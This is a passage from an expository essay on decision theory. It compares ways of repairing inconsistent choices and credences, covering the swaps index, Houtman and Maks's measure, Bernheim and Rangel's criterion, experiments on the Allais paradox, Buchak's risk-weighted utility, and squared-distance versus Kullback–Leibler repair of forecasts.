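Another test of the measures is whether they find a person's true ranking when there is one. Apesteguia and Ballester consider a person who sometimes fails to choose by their true ranking. Suppose that for any two options, across all the menus that contain both, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one, and more often if the data include choices from a menu of just those two. Then the true ranking minimises the swaps, and it is the only ranking that does so if the data cover every menu.

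The proof starts from any ranking other than the true one. Such a ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the menus that contain both. The person chooses the better option from those menus at least as often as the worse one, so the exchange cannot increase the number of swaps. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking.

Houtman and Maks's measure can fail under the same condition. Suppose a person's true ranking is x-y-z. They choose x ten times and y twice from all three options, and y twice and z three times when only y and z are available. Overall they choose y four times and z three times, so the condition holds. The ranking x-y-z requires discarding five observations, but x-z-y requires only four, so Houtman and Maks's measure gives the wrong ranking. The swaps index gives the right one, because x-y-z requires five swaps and x-z-y requires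 six.

That example depends on a menu from which the person chooses the worse option more often than the better one. Apesteguia and Ballester show that three standard families of models satisfy their condition: those where random errors disturb the value of each option, those where the person's hand "trembles" and misses the best option, and those where choosing carefully takes effort. Their proofs establish the stronger result that people in these models choose a better option at least as often as a worse one from every menu. The true ranking is then also consistent with the most observations, so Houtman and Maks's measure recovers it too. For these models, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the swaps index when there is plenty of data.

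It doesn't apply directly to the six days at the canteen either. The man took a over d, d over b, and b over a, each more often than the reverse. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking meets the condition.

With so few choices, the best ranking depends on how he makes mistakes. Suppose that on each day he misses the best dish with probability μ, and then takes any of the others with equal chance. The probability of his six choices is

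- (μ/3)(1 − μ)⁵ if his true ranking is c-b-a-d, and
- μ²(1 − μ)⁴ if it is d-c-b-a.

Of the 24 possible rankings, the most probable is c-b-a-d if μ is below a quarter, and d-c-b-a if μ is between a quarter and a half. Suppose instead that he considers the dishes from best to worst, and passes over each with probability μ until he takes one or reaches the last. Taking the worst of four dishes then requires three lapses in a row, which has probability μ³, and d-c-b-a is the most probable ranking for every μ below a half. Both are "tremble" models, but they give different rankings when μ is below a quarter, so part of the dispute about the axiom is a factual one about human error. Six choices are hardly enough to reveal both his ranking and his error rate, though. The same difficulty arises in the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's work.

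Some mistakes make both measures misleading, however much data there is. Apesteguia and Ballester mention people who overlook some options, and so may rarely choose good ones. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, model a person who deliberates with probability α and otherwise follows intuition, choosing whatever is most attractive or noticeable. Suppose the person always chooses x over y when deliberating, but chooses y nine times out of ten when following intuition. With α = 0.1, they choose x on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of occasions, and with α = 0.3, on 37%. Both measures rank y above x both times. They also count the choices of x as the mistakes, so the person seems less consistent when they deliberate more often. Masatlioglu and Vu warn that the swaps index can mislead in this way, and recommend α as the measure of rationality instead. Using α requires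 accepting their model of how people choose.

### Comparisons on real data

Apesteguia and Ballester apply several measures to an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy made perfectly consistent choices. Among the other 58, the swaps index and Houtman and Maks's measure ordered people by inconsistency in almost the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but they ordered some pairs of people differently. For one participant, discarding two of the 11 choices made the rest consistent, but those two required five swaps. Another participant needed three discards but only three swaps.

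*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China with 22 investment decisions the same people made in an experiment. It scores both sets of choices with Houtman and Maks's measure and three others, which use prices to calculate how costly the inconsistencies are. On every measure, a person's consistency in the supermarket was uncorrelated with their consistency in the experiment. In a second experiment, with 302 customers, consistency was moderately correlated across decisions about risk, sharing and food. Consistency seems to depend heavily on the setting, so a low error rate in one setting is weak evidence about the error rate in another.

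Both studies compare scores, and similar scores do not imply similar rankings. For the man in the canteen, one measure discards one choice in six and the other makes two swaps in six choices, so he could count as fairly consistent on both even though they give him different favourite dishes. A low score also doesn't show that the choices determine a single ranking, although Apesteguia and Ballester suggest using the score to judge how credible the ranking is. Suppose someone faces each pair of three options equally often and always chooses in a cycle. The score is 1/3, and three rankings tie for nearest. Someone else follows the ranking x-y-z 55% of the time in each pair. This person's score is higher, at 0.45, but x-y-z is the only nearest ranking. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) makes the related criticism that the swaps index is largely insensitive to whether a person's choice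 probabilities form a cycle.

Researchers sometimes choose a measure for practical reasons. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses Houtman and Maks's measure on survey data because it does not require shrinking a budget towards a fixed point. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* notes that it is unclear how to compute the swaps index when subjects may choose several options at once. The two measures have different technical faults when people choose among infinitely many bundles of goods. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) proves that the swaps index is continuous in this setting but can give a score of zero to choices that no well-behaved utility function explains. Houtman and Maks's measure does not give such choices a score of zero, but its score can jump after a tiny change in the data. Neither the practical reasons nor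 the technical faults bear on which ranking is better for the person.

### Keeping only uncontradicted comparisons

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count x as better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, Bernheim and Rangel leave the two unranked rather than choosing a nearest ranking.

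In the canteen, four comparisons remain: d over b, d over c, c over b, and b over a. The man's choices between a and d contradict each other, so those two are left unranked. There is no direct evidence on a against c, because he took d on the only day the canteen offered both. Bernheim and Rangel assume that we know what a person would choose from every finite menu, so they would need to find out what he takes when only a and c are on offer.

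Linking the surviving comparisons together would give d-c-b-a, the ranking with the fewest swaps. But it would also put d above a, against his choice on two days. Bernheim and Rangel do not require transitivity, so they can leave a and d unranked. Their criterion never ranks an option above one the person chose from the same menu, and they prove that every other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs. If all four dishes are available, d is the only one with nothing ranked above it, but if only a and d are available, the criterion does not decide between them.

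The comparisons may not form a complete ranking, but they cannot form a cycle when the data cover every finite menu. Suppose there were a cycle, and the person chose from a menu of just the options in it. Whatever the person took, a better option would have been available, which the definition of "better" rules out. The woman looking for a flat can therefore break her cycle by saying which of the three flats she would take if she could have any of them. If she takes a, this contradicts her choice of c over a, leaving a over b and b over c, with a and c unranked.

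A drawback of Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is that it ignores how often a person makes each choice. One contrary choice removes a comparison, even if a thousand others support it. One choice can also establish a comparison despite a lot of indirect evidence against it. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, nearly all of a person's choices are between x and y, where the person takes x, or between y and z, where the person takes y. The person also once takes y from all three options and once takes z over x. The ranking with the fewest swaps is x-y-z, but Bernheim and Rangel's criterion puts z above x because the person never took x when z was available.

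If too many pairs remain unranked, Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude some choices. They recommend this when there is evidence that the person misunderstood what was available. American visitors to Britain, for example, sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, which does not show that they want to be hit by a car. In the canteen, if the man did not notice all the dishes on the crowded day, excluding that day leaves choices that support c-b-a-d. If a had the wrong label on the two days he took it over d, excluding those days gives d-c-b-a. The counts cannot decide between these rankings, but such evidence could.

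Without such evidence, one might exclude the choices that do not fit the general pattern. Bernheim and Rangel point out that all behaviour is coherent within a narrow enough scope, since any single choice is consistent with itself. They have no general rule for deciding what scope is too narrow. One such rule would be to exclude the fewest choices, which is Houtman and Maks's approach.

### Whether there is a ranking to find

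Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on after reasoning correctly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and argue that it implicitly treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how the agent's preferences are expressed in behaviour. Thoma (2020) calls the version in a later book by Sugden a powerful critique of what many recent approaches have in common.

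The man in the canteen may know all the facts about the dishes and make no mistake in logic, yet still be drawn to dish a when he compares it only with d, and to d when he sees the whole counter. Correct reasoning would then not tell us which choice expressed his real preference. The models of error in the recovery theorem assume that he has a true ranking. If he doesn't, the theorem has nothing to recover, the rankings c-b-a-d and d-c-b-a are two summaries of his behaviour, and it is indeterminate which is correct.

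The objection has less force against Bernheim and Rangel, who define welfare directly by choices and say that choices deserve respect "because they are choices", whether or not they reflect anything else. It also doesn't rule out a modest reading of the swaps index. Apesteguia and Ballester sometimes write about recovering a true preference, but they also call their ranking the best approximation to a person's choices, which can exist without an inner agent. A ranking that closely summarises the man's behaviour may still have nothing to do with his welfare, so we would need some other reason to think it represents what is good for him.

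*The econ within or the econ above* offers the most promising answer by distinguishing two notions of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, which raises the question of what an undistorted reasoner inside them would conclude. Structural rationality concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together. Using the structural notion, an economist can say that the man's preferences don't fit together, and look for preferences that would, without claiming that he already has them somewhere inside. The coherent ranking is a standard for his preferences, much as a consistent set of beliefs can be a standard for someone whose beliefs contradict each other.

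This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it makes choosing among rankings harder, because c-b-a-d and d-c-b-a are both coherent. On the procedural view, there was supposed to be a fact about what the man would have chosen after reasoning well. The structural view relies on the similarity criterion to narrow down the candidates, and that criterion gives different answers depending on whether taking d from the full menu counts as one mistake or three. Letting the man choose for himself avoids the need for a ranking as long as the canteen can keep serving all four dishes, but it doesn't help a manager who has to cut the menu to one.

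## The Allais gambles, and how people repair their own choices

The man in the canteen always knew what he would get, but choices between lotteries can be inconsistent in a further way. Researchers have shown people their own inconsistent choices of this kind and let them revise them. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example of this inconsistency in 1953. In the version below, a woman will draw one ticket out of 100. She chooses between A and B, and then, for a separate draw, between C and D.

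| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Gamble A pays $1 million for certain. B gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and D gives a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a guaranteed $1 million. They also choose D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is five times as big.

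Together, these choices break the independence axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so under the axiom only tickets 1 to 11 can matter. On those tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Someone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

### One threshold and two repairs

Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $5 million at 1, and write v for the utility of $1 million.

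- She prefers A to B only if v > 0.89v + 0.10. Subtracting 0.89v from both sides leaves 0.11v > 0.10, so v must be above 10/11, or about 0.909.
- She prefers D to C only if 0.10 > 0.11v, so v must be below 10/11.

No value of v preserves both of her choices. Any value above 10/11 keeps her choice of A and reverses her choice of D, and any value below 10/11 does the opposite. Each repair reverses one preference, so counting reversals gives a tie.

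Each repair is also consistent with many different utilities. If she keeps D over C, and prefers more money to less, v can lie between 0 and 10/11. At 0.2 she would give up a certain million for a coin toss that pays $5 million or nothing, while at 0.9 she would refuse. If she keeps A over B, v lies in a narrower range, between 10/11 and 1, but at 0.92 she would still exchange the certain million for a 95% chance of $5 million, and at 0.99 she would not. A friend investing her money would therefore need to know much more than which choice to reverse.

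When v is exactly 10/11, she is indifferent between A and B and between C and D. Whether this is a good compromise depends on how the distance measure treats indifference. If it counts only reversals, 10/11 has none and is the unique answer. If it counts arrow changes, as niplav does for options without risk, each indifference adds one arrow, for a total of two changes, the same as reversing a single preference. Every value of v between 0 and 1 is then equally near.

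The boundary value also implies oddly exact preferences that nothing in her two choices suggests. She would take a 91% chance of $5 million over a certain $1 million but refuse a 90% chance, and she would switch from A to B if B's top prize rose by ten dollars.

Strengths of preference can break the tie, as they did for the three flats. In any expected-utility replacement, A beats B by 0.11v − 0.10, and C beats D by the same amount. Suppose she prefers A to B by 0.006 and D to C by 0.002, on a scale where $5 million is worth 1. Least squares would average these into a margin of (0.006 − 0.002)/2 = 0.002. That gives v = 0.927, and she would switch from D to C. If the two strengths were equal, v would be 10/11. Since v cannot exceed 1, A can never beat B by more than 0.01. A woman who cares a lot about certainty might prefer A by 0.05, which no expected-utility replacement could come near.

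### Counting more lotteries

Two choices are very little evidence, and asking her about more lotteries might settle which repair is nearer. The pairs A–B and C–D differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. We can build intermediate pairs by letting some of those 89 tickets pay $1 million and the rest nothing. Suppose she takes the safer option only when more than 80 of the 89 pay $1 million.

An expected-utility replacement has to choose the safer option in all of these pairs or the riskier option in all of them (leaving aside the boundary value). Now compare two surveys, each with ten pairs:

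- One survey uses pairs in which 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80 of the shared tickets pay $1 million, plus the pair in which all 89 do. She takes the riskier option nine times, so a value of v below 10/11 is nearer.
- The other uses the pair in which none of the shared tickets pays, and the nine pairs in which 81 to 89 of them do. She takes the safer option nine times, so a value above 10/11 is nearer.

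Her preferences are the same in both surveys, so the result depends on which pairs the researcher selects. Counting all 90 possible pairs favors the riskier repair by 81 to 9, but that count is neutral only among lotteries of this shape. The shared tickets could also pay $5 million, $2 million, or a much smaller amount, and each added prize creates new pairs about which she may have either view.

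There are infinitely many lotteries, so we can't count them all and have to decide how much weight to give each region of them. Weighting lotteries by how often she will face them is a sensible way to limit the practical harm of a repair, but the replacement would then change if she moved from an insurance office to a casino, even if her preferences stayed the same. niplav tried representing inconsistent preferences over lotteries as a network of weighted comparisons and as an arbitrary relation over all lotteries, and found neither satisfactory.

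### Showing people the conflict

Perhaps the woman can settle the matter herself. The statistician Leonard Savage did so in the 1950s. When Allais put such gambles to him, he made the same pattern of choices, though his own theory of rational choice ruled it out. He then set out the tickets in a table like the one above, saw that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference within each pair, and switched from D to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote him as saying he had "corrected an error". But the table showed only that one of his choices had to change, and he could have satisfied his theory equally well by keeping D and switching from A to B.

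Most people are less attached to Savage's theory than he was. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind. People who broke the axiom then read an argument for following it, and people who followed it read an argument for Allais's choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that few of them changed their choices. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern afterwards.

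With 29 people and no money at stake, this was weak evidence, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger studies that support it. One of these paid 147 people according to their choices. Of these, 60 broke the axiom before reading any argument, and 61 did afterwards. The total barely changed, but many people switched: 32 of the 60 who had broken the axiom changed their choices to fit it, and 33 of the 87 who had followed it stopped doing so.

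The arguments also changed which inconsistent pattern was more common. At first, about as many people chose B and C as chose A and D. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 chose A and D, the only inconsistent pattern the experimenters had given an argument for. So people do revise their choices, but how they revise them depends partly on which argument they read. If the friend wants the woman's own verdict, showing her only Savage's table will not be enough.

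### Letting people choose the rule as well

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid giving advice. They recruited 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, for an experiment in three stages. The subjects first considered general rules of choice, drawn as diagrams in which colored circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Adopting a rule meant agreeing to let the experimenters use it to make a choice that the subject would otherwise make. The subjects then chose between lotteries that earlier research had found likely to produce violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

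Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered subjects the opposite of each rule, to test whether people would adopt any rule they were shown. The opposite of independence, for example, reverses a person's preference between two lotteries whenever the same third lottery is mixed into both. In the laboratory, 83% of subjects adopted independence and 14% adopted its opposite. Of those who adopted independence, 75% broke it at least once.

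Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online version with 500 people, using only independence, its opposite and a few rules to disguise the purpose. The results for the conflicts were as follows:

| Rule | Number of conflicts | Left as they were | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 34% | 16% | 3% |
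| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 24% | 28% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 31% | 24% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 31% | 22% | 6% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 17% | 66% | 5% | 12% |

Across all six rules tested in the laboratory, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of 468 conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but they do not claim this of violations in general.

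The evidence for independence is much weaker than it looks from the total. Online, people changed their choices to fit independence exactly as often as they changed them to fit its opposite, a rule designed to be unappealing. Some were probably confused or deferring to whichever rule they had ticked earlier. The results for transitivity were far stronger, so a woman with circular preferences over flats is more likely to regard them as a mistake than a woman who makes Allais's choices is to regard her choices as one.

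The Allais choices also break a narrower rule that the experiment included, called branch independence. Under this rule, replacing the part that two lotteries share with another shared part should not change which lottery a person prefers. Subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 55% of conflicts and never simply dropped it, but there were only 22 such conflicts, all from a single question.

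A person who makes Allais's choices and also adopts the independence rule prefers A to B, D to C, and following the rule to breaking it. These three preferences are inconsistent together, but giving up any one of them restores consistency, just as reversing any one of three preferences breaks the cycle of flats. Counting the rule as one more preference therefore adds a third option to the tie. Giving the rule extra weight because it covers many choices would favor keeping it, but somebody would again have to decide how much a general preference counts against a particular one.

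The category "changed choices to fit the rule" also combines opposite repairs. A subject who switched from D to C and one who switched from A to B would both fall into it. Nielsen and Rehbeck do not say whether the revised choices were more or less cautious, because they selected the lotteries to produce violations, not to measure attitudes to risk. The display might even have made one repair more likely. It explained which choice the rule would have produced instead, and applying a rule of the form "if you prefer this, then you must prefer that" means keeping one choice and changing the other.

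### What a revision reveals

People who leave a conflict unresolved may be rejecting the axiom, or they may be tired. Laboratory subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where declining a rule cost a dollar and people therefore faced more conflicts, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Fatigue seems to explain some of the unresolved conflicts, so the friend should not assume that someone who leaves a conflict unresolved approves of both choices.

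Revisions are also hard to interpret. Online, people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped independence in 17%. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either, at 27% and 30%. If violations were just errors that reflection removes, we would expect more reflective people to favor independence more often. People who changed their choices took 28 seconds to make their first click, compared with 41 for those who dropped independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a quick response can indicate a strong preference, but it could also mean that someone accepted the rule's answer without much thought.

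One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices were the ones that "troubled me most to choose", and switched them all to what the rule would have picked. This person may have had no settled preference in those cases and used the rule to create one. If so, the revision still gives a friend good reason to act on the new choices, because the participant now endorses them, but it isn't evidence that they correctly interpret the earlier preferences.

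Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time, allowing for each person having supplied several observations. They found that people revised towards a rule more often than towards its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, someone who picks an option from three must still pick it when one of the other two is removed. The man in the canteen broke a version of it when he took d from four dishes but preferred a when offered only a and d.

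Bayle and colleagues then tested this rule on 451 people online, and 78% of them adopted it. Those who had adopted and broken it changed their choices to correct an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference between the rules therefore also appeared online, but the figure for the sensible rule was 71% in the original laboratory data, so the setting matters a great deal. In the online sample, 51% also adopted the opposite rule, which suggests that many people were not reading closely.

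To make the results easier to interpret, Bayle and colleagues had to change some of the lotteries so that each conflict was separate from the others. In the original design, one choice between two options could conflict with several choices among three, and a subject could restore consistency by changing either the two-option choice or the three-option ones. An experimenter can separate conflicts this way, but a person's preferences outside the laboratory usually overlap.

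Bayle and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak results on independence. People may reject the axiom, or it may be too complicated for them to see that they have broken it, even when someone points this out. If the woman rejects the axiom, the friend has no reason to enforce it, but if she can't see the conflict, the friend should explain it better.

### Changing the presentation

An experimenter can also point out an inconsistency without mentioning any rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. They presented equivalent decisions in different ways, showed the students where their answers disagreed, and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices fitted all but one of the axioms better. The students never saw an axiom, so they could not reject one.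 Their revisions show that people dislike giving different answers to what they recognise as the same question, which commits them to less than accepting independence for every lottery would.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the axioms look too attractive by placing them beside absurd rules. The design also offered revisions only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it, not to those who had rejected it. Herweg and colleagues removed the absurd rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let everyone revisit all their choices, even consistent ones. They tested four rules, including transitivity and branch independence.

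They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, a single random draw decides what both options pay:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30, but Option 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Option 2 only 38%, so Option 1 is better if only the chances of each prize matter. But in the last column, someone who chose Option 1 gets nothing and knows that Option 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret may choose Option 2 deliberately. An earlier experiment with 90 people used a version of this pair with smaller prizes, and 42% chose Option 2.

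With these changes, the proportion of people who initially adopted a rule ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the rule. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person later changes their choices to fit the rule and ends up endorsing it. They call it intentional if the person keeps breaking the rule and ends up not endorsing it. Nearly 70% of the violations that met either definition were intentional. Of the roughly half of subjects who had a clear overall pattern, 24% never broke a rule, 24% made only mistakes, and 52% intentionally broke at least one rule.

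These figures don't refute Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because the lotteries were selected to make regret salient and the other half of the subjects fitted no category. But they show that the proportion of "mistakes" depends on the experimenter's materials and definitions. Herweg and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which such effects largely disappeared when subjects read a verbal description instead of a table of outcomes. So a person deciding between repairs might choose differently after reading a description than after seeing a table.

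When a person's revised answer stays the same across different arguments and displays, I think the friend should act on it, because a stable answer is a better reason than any count of reversals. Existing experiments on independence give little reason to expect such stability often.

### Whether the choices need repair at all

Some philosophers think the woman has made no mistake. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to a chance of doing better than the worst case. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of getting at least that improvement, and r is a function describing the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

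Suppose the woman has r(p) = p² and values $1 million at v = 0.5. Then:

- A is worth 0.5.
- B is worth 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.495.
- C is worth 0.11² × 0.5 = 0.006.
- D is worth 0.10² × 1 = 0.010.

She prefers A to B and D to C, without any inconsistency by the theory's standard, so nothing needs replacing.

The usual objection concerns choices over time. Suppose the woman plans to take A. Before paying out, the organisers tell her that her ticket is between 1 and 11, and offer to let her switch to B. She now compares a certain million, worth 0.5, with a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² = 0.83. She switches, although she preferred A before the draw and always knew she might hear this news. Someone who maximises expected utility would never depart from a plan in this way. Buchak's defenders can answer that she should foresee the temptation and keep to her plan, much as Carlsmith's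 intransitive person avoids the money pump. People have long disagreed about whether a rational person can stick to a plan she no longer likes, and the Allais choices do not settle the question.

People who accept expected utility can also leave the choices alone by describing the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing may feel worse after turning down a certain million. If that outcome has a utility of −0.2 instead of 0, B's expected utility falls by 0.002, and the woman prefers A to B whenever v is above 0.098/0.11, or about 0.891. With v = 0.9, both of her choices then maximise expected utility. The friend could ask her whether she would really feel that way. But someone has to decide which feelings count, because if any feeling about a choice can be part of its outcome, every pattern of choices satisfies independence, and the axiom can no longer be used to find choices that need repair.

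How much of the original values survives therefore also depends on which standard of coherence we choose. The woman must give up one of her two preferences under expected utility, but can keep both under Buchak's theory. Buchak's theory doesn't give a single answer either. With r(p) = p², any v between about 0.33 and 0.83 fits her choices, and other functions r fit them too. She would exchange a certain $1 million for a 60% chance of $5 million if v = 0.34, but not if v = 0.8. niplav uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as the current state of the art, but gives a 57% probability that a better theory will supersede them.

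We can't choose between the standards by similarity alone. A looser standard allows everything that a stricter one allows, and usually more, so its nearest replacement is never farther from the original. Choosing by similarity would therefore always lead us to the loosest standard, and the loosest possible standard accepts every inconsistent preference unchanged.

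## Why overall similarity may not be well defined

Even when everyone agrees on a standard of coherence, the similarity criterion works only if there is a fact about which coherent replacement is most like the original. Such a fact is easier to look for with beliefs than with preferences, because the simplest case of inconsistent beliefs involves only two numbers.

### Two repairs of a forecast

A man is 0.8 confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 confident that it will not. Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences. Credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but his add up to 1.2. A coherent replacement has credence p in rain and 1 − p in no rain, so repairing his credences means choosing one number, p.

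If we measure distance by squared differences, we minimise

(p − 0.8)² + (1 − p − 0.4)².

The slope of this expression is 2(p − 0.8) − 2(0.6 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7, so the nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, compares credences by their ratios. For a coherent replacement it equals

p log(p/0.8) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.4) + 0.2.

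The slope is now log(p/0.8) − log((1 − p)/0.4), which is zero when p/0.8 = (1 − p)/0.4. So p must be twice 1 − p, and the nearest pair is 2/3 and 1/3.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) gives the general rule for claims of which exactly one must be true. Minimizing squared distance shifts every credence by the same amount, while minimizing Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies every credence by the same factor. The man's credences of 0.8 and 0.4 differ by 0.4, and one is twice the other. No coherent pair keeps both the difference and the ratio, because only 0.7 and 0.3 keeps the difference and only 2/3 and 1/3 keeps the ratio.

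If someone offers him a ticket for 68 cents that pays $1 if it rains, he should buy it if his credence in rain is 0.7 but not if it is 2/3. The two measures can disagree by much more. Credences of 0.10 and 0.01 become about 0.55 and 0.45 under squared distance, but 0.91 and 0.09 under Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each measure gives one answer, but the answers differ, as they did for reversal counting and least squares with the three flats.

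### Whether accuracy can choose the measure

Pettigrew offers a reason for moving to the nearest coherent credences at all. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, and to 0 if the claim is false. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for a large family of distance measures, the nearest coherent credences are closer to the truth than the original ones whatever turns out to be true. Both measures belong to this family, so we can check the result for the man's forecast:

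| Credences in rain and no rain | Squared distance from the truth: rain | Squared distance: no rain | Kullback–Leibler: rain | Kullback–Leibler: no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 (original) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

By squared distance, 0.7 and 0.3 are an improvement whether or not it rains, but 2/3 and 1/3 are worse than the original if it rains. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, 2/3 and 1/3 are an improvement whether or not it rains, but 0.7 and 0.3 are worse if it stays dry. No value of p guarantees an improvement by both measures, since the values that do so run from about 0.684 to 0.707 by squared distance and from about 0.655 to 0.672 by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Accuracy is therefore a reason for the man to repair his credences, but he has to choose a measure of accuracy before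 he can work out how.

Pettigrew reviews several arguments for choosing one measure. Squared distance is the only one in the family that gives the same distance between two sets of credences in both directions. But using it to learn from new evidence leads to rules that seem defective, whereas Kullback–Leibler divergence supports the standard rule, conditionalisation. Pettigrew also cites Schervish's result that people who expect to face different decisions will value accuracy by different measures. If so, the right repair of the forecast depends partly on what the man wants to use it for.

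Another argument concerns the order in which we repair and combine opinions. Pettigrew imagines two flu experts, Amira, who has credences of 0.5 that a pandemic will occur and 0.1 that it won't, and Benito, who has 0.2 and 0.6. If we average their credences and then repair the result, squared distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence both give 0.5 for a pandemic. If we repair each expert's credences first and then average, squared distance still gives 0.5, but Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 0.54. Pettigrew proves that squared distance is the only measure in the family for which the order never matters when we average. Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same advantage when we combine credences by multiplying instead of adding them. He calls such results "philosophical booster rockets" because they extend an argument for a way of combining opinions into an argument for a measure, but support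 neither without that argument.

### Accuracy for preferences

Tomorrow's weather will show how accurate the man was, whichever measure he uses. Preferences can be checked in this way only if there is something they are supposed to match.

Suppose the woman looking for a flat has true scores for the three flats and reports her strengths of preference, 5, 2 and 1, with some error. Least squares then has the same kind of guarantee. Her true strengths lie on the plane of consistent strengths, and least squares moves her reported strengths perpendicularly onto that plane. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the truth therefore falls by exactly 21⅓, wherever on the plane the truth is. Counting reversals has no such guarantee. If her true ordering is c-b-a, her original cycle gets two of the three comparisons wrong, but the nearest ordering, a-b-c, gets all three wrong.

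This strengthens the case for least squares, but only if she has hidden scores and squared error is the right measure of error. If she has no such scores, her verdict after reflection might serve as the target instead, but people who reconsidered Allais's gambles gave different verdicts after hearing different arguments, so she may have several possible verdicts. If there are facts about what is good for her that do not depend on her preferences, a friend should look for those facts directly, treating her present preferences as evidence about them, instead of aiming for similarity.

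### Three respects in a circle

Each measure so far covers only one kind of similarity, but a person's values have several features worth keeping. Suppose a man has inconsistent preferences about work, family and money, and an adviser proposes three coherent replacements, P, Q and R. For each one, she checks how many of his 100 stated rankings it keeps, how many of those are among his ten strongest commitments, and what share of last year's choices he would make again under it.

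| Replacement | Rankings kept | Strongest commitments kept | Choices kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 of 100 | 5 of 10 | 70% |
| Q | 80 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 60% |
| R | 70 of 100 | 7 of 10 | 80% |

P is more similar to the original than Q in rankings and choices. Q is more similar than R in rankings and commitments, and R is more similar than P in commitments and choices. "More similar in most respects" therefore forms a cycle, like the one the adviser wanted to use similarity to remove, which arose when the woman compared flats by rent, size and journey.

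In *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010), Michael Morreau uses an example with this structure to argue against the idea of overall similarity. His main target is the philosopher David Lewis, who used the idea to explain counterfactuals such as "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". For Lewis, this is true if some possible world where kangaroos have no tails and topple over is more like ours than any world where they have no tails and don't topple over. Morreau argues that no acceptable rule can combine similarities in various respects into an overall comparison.

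### Arrow's theorem

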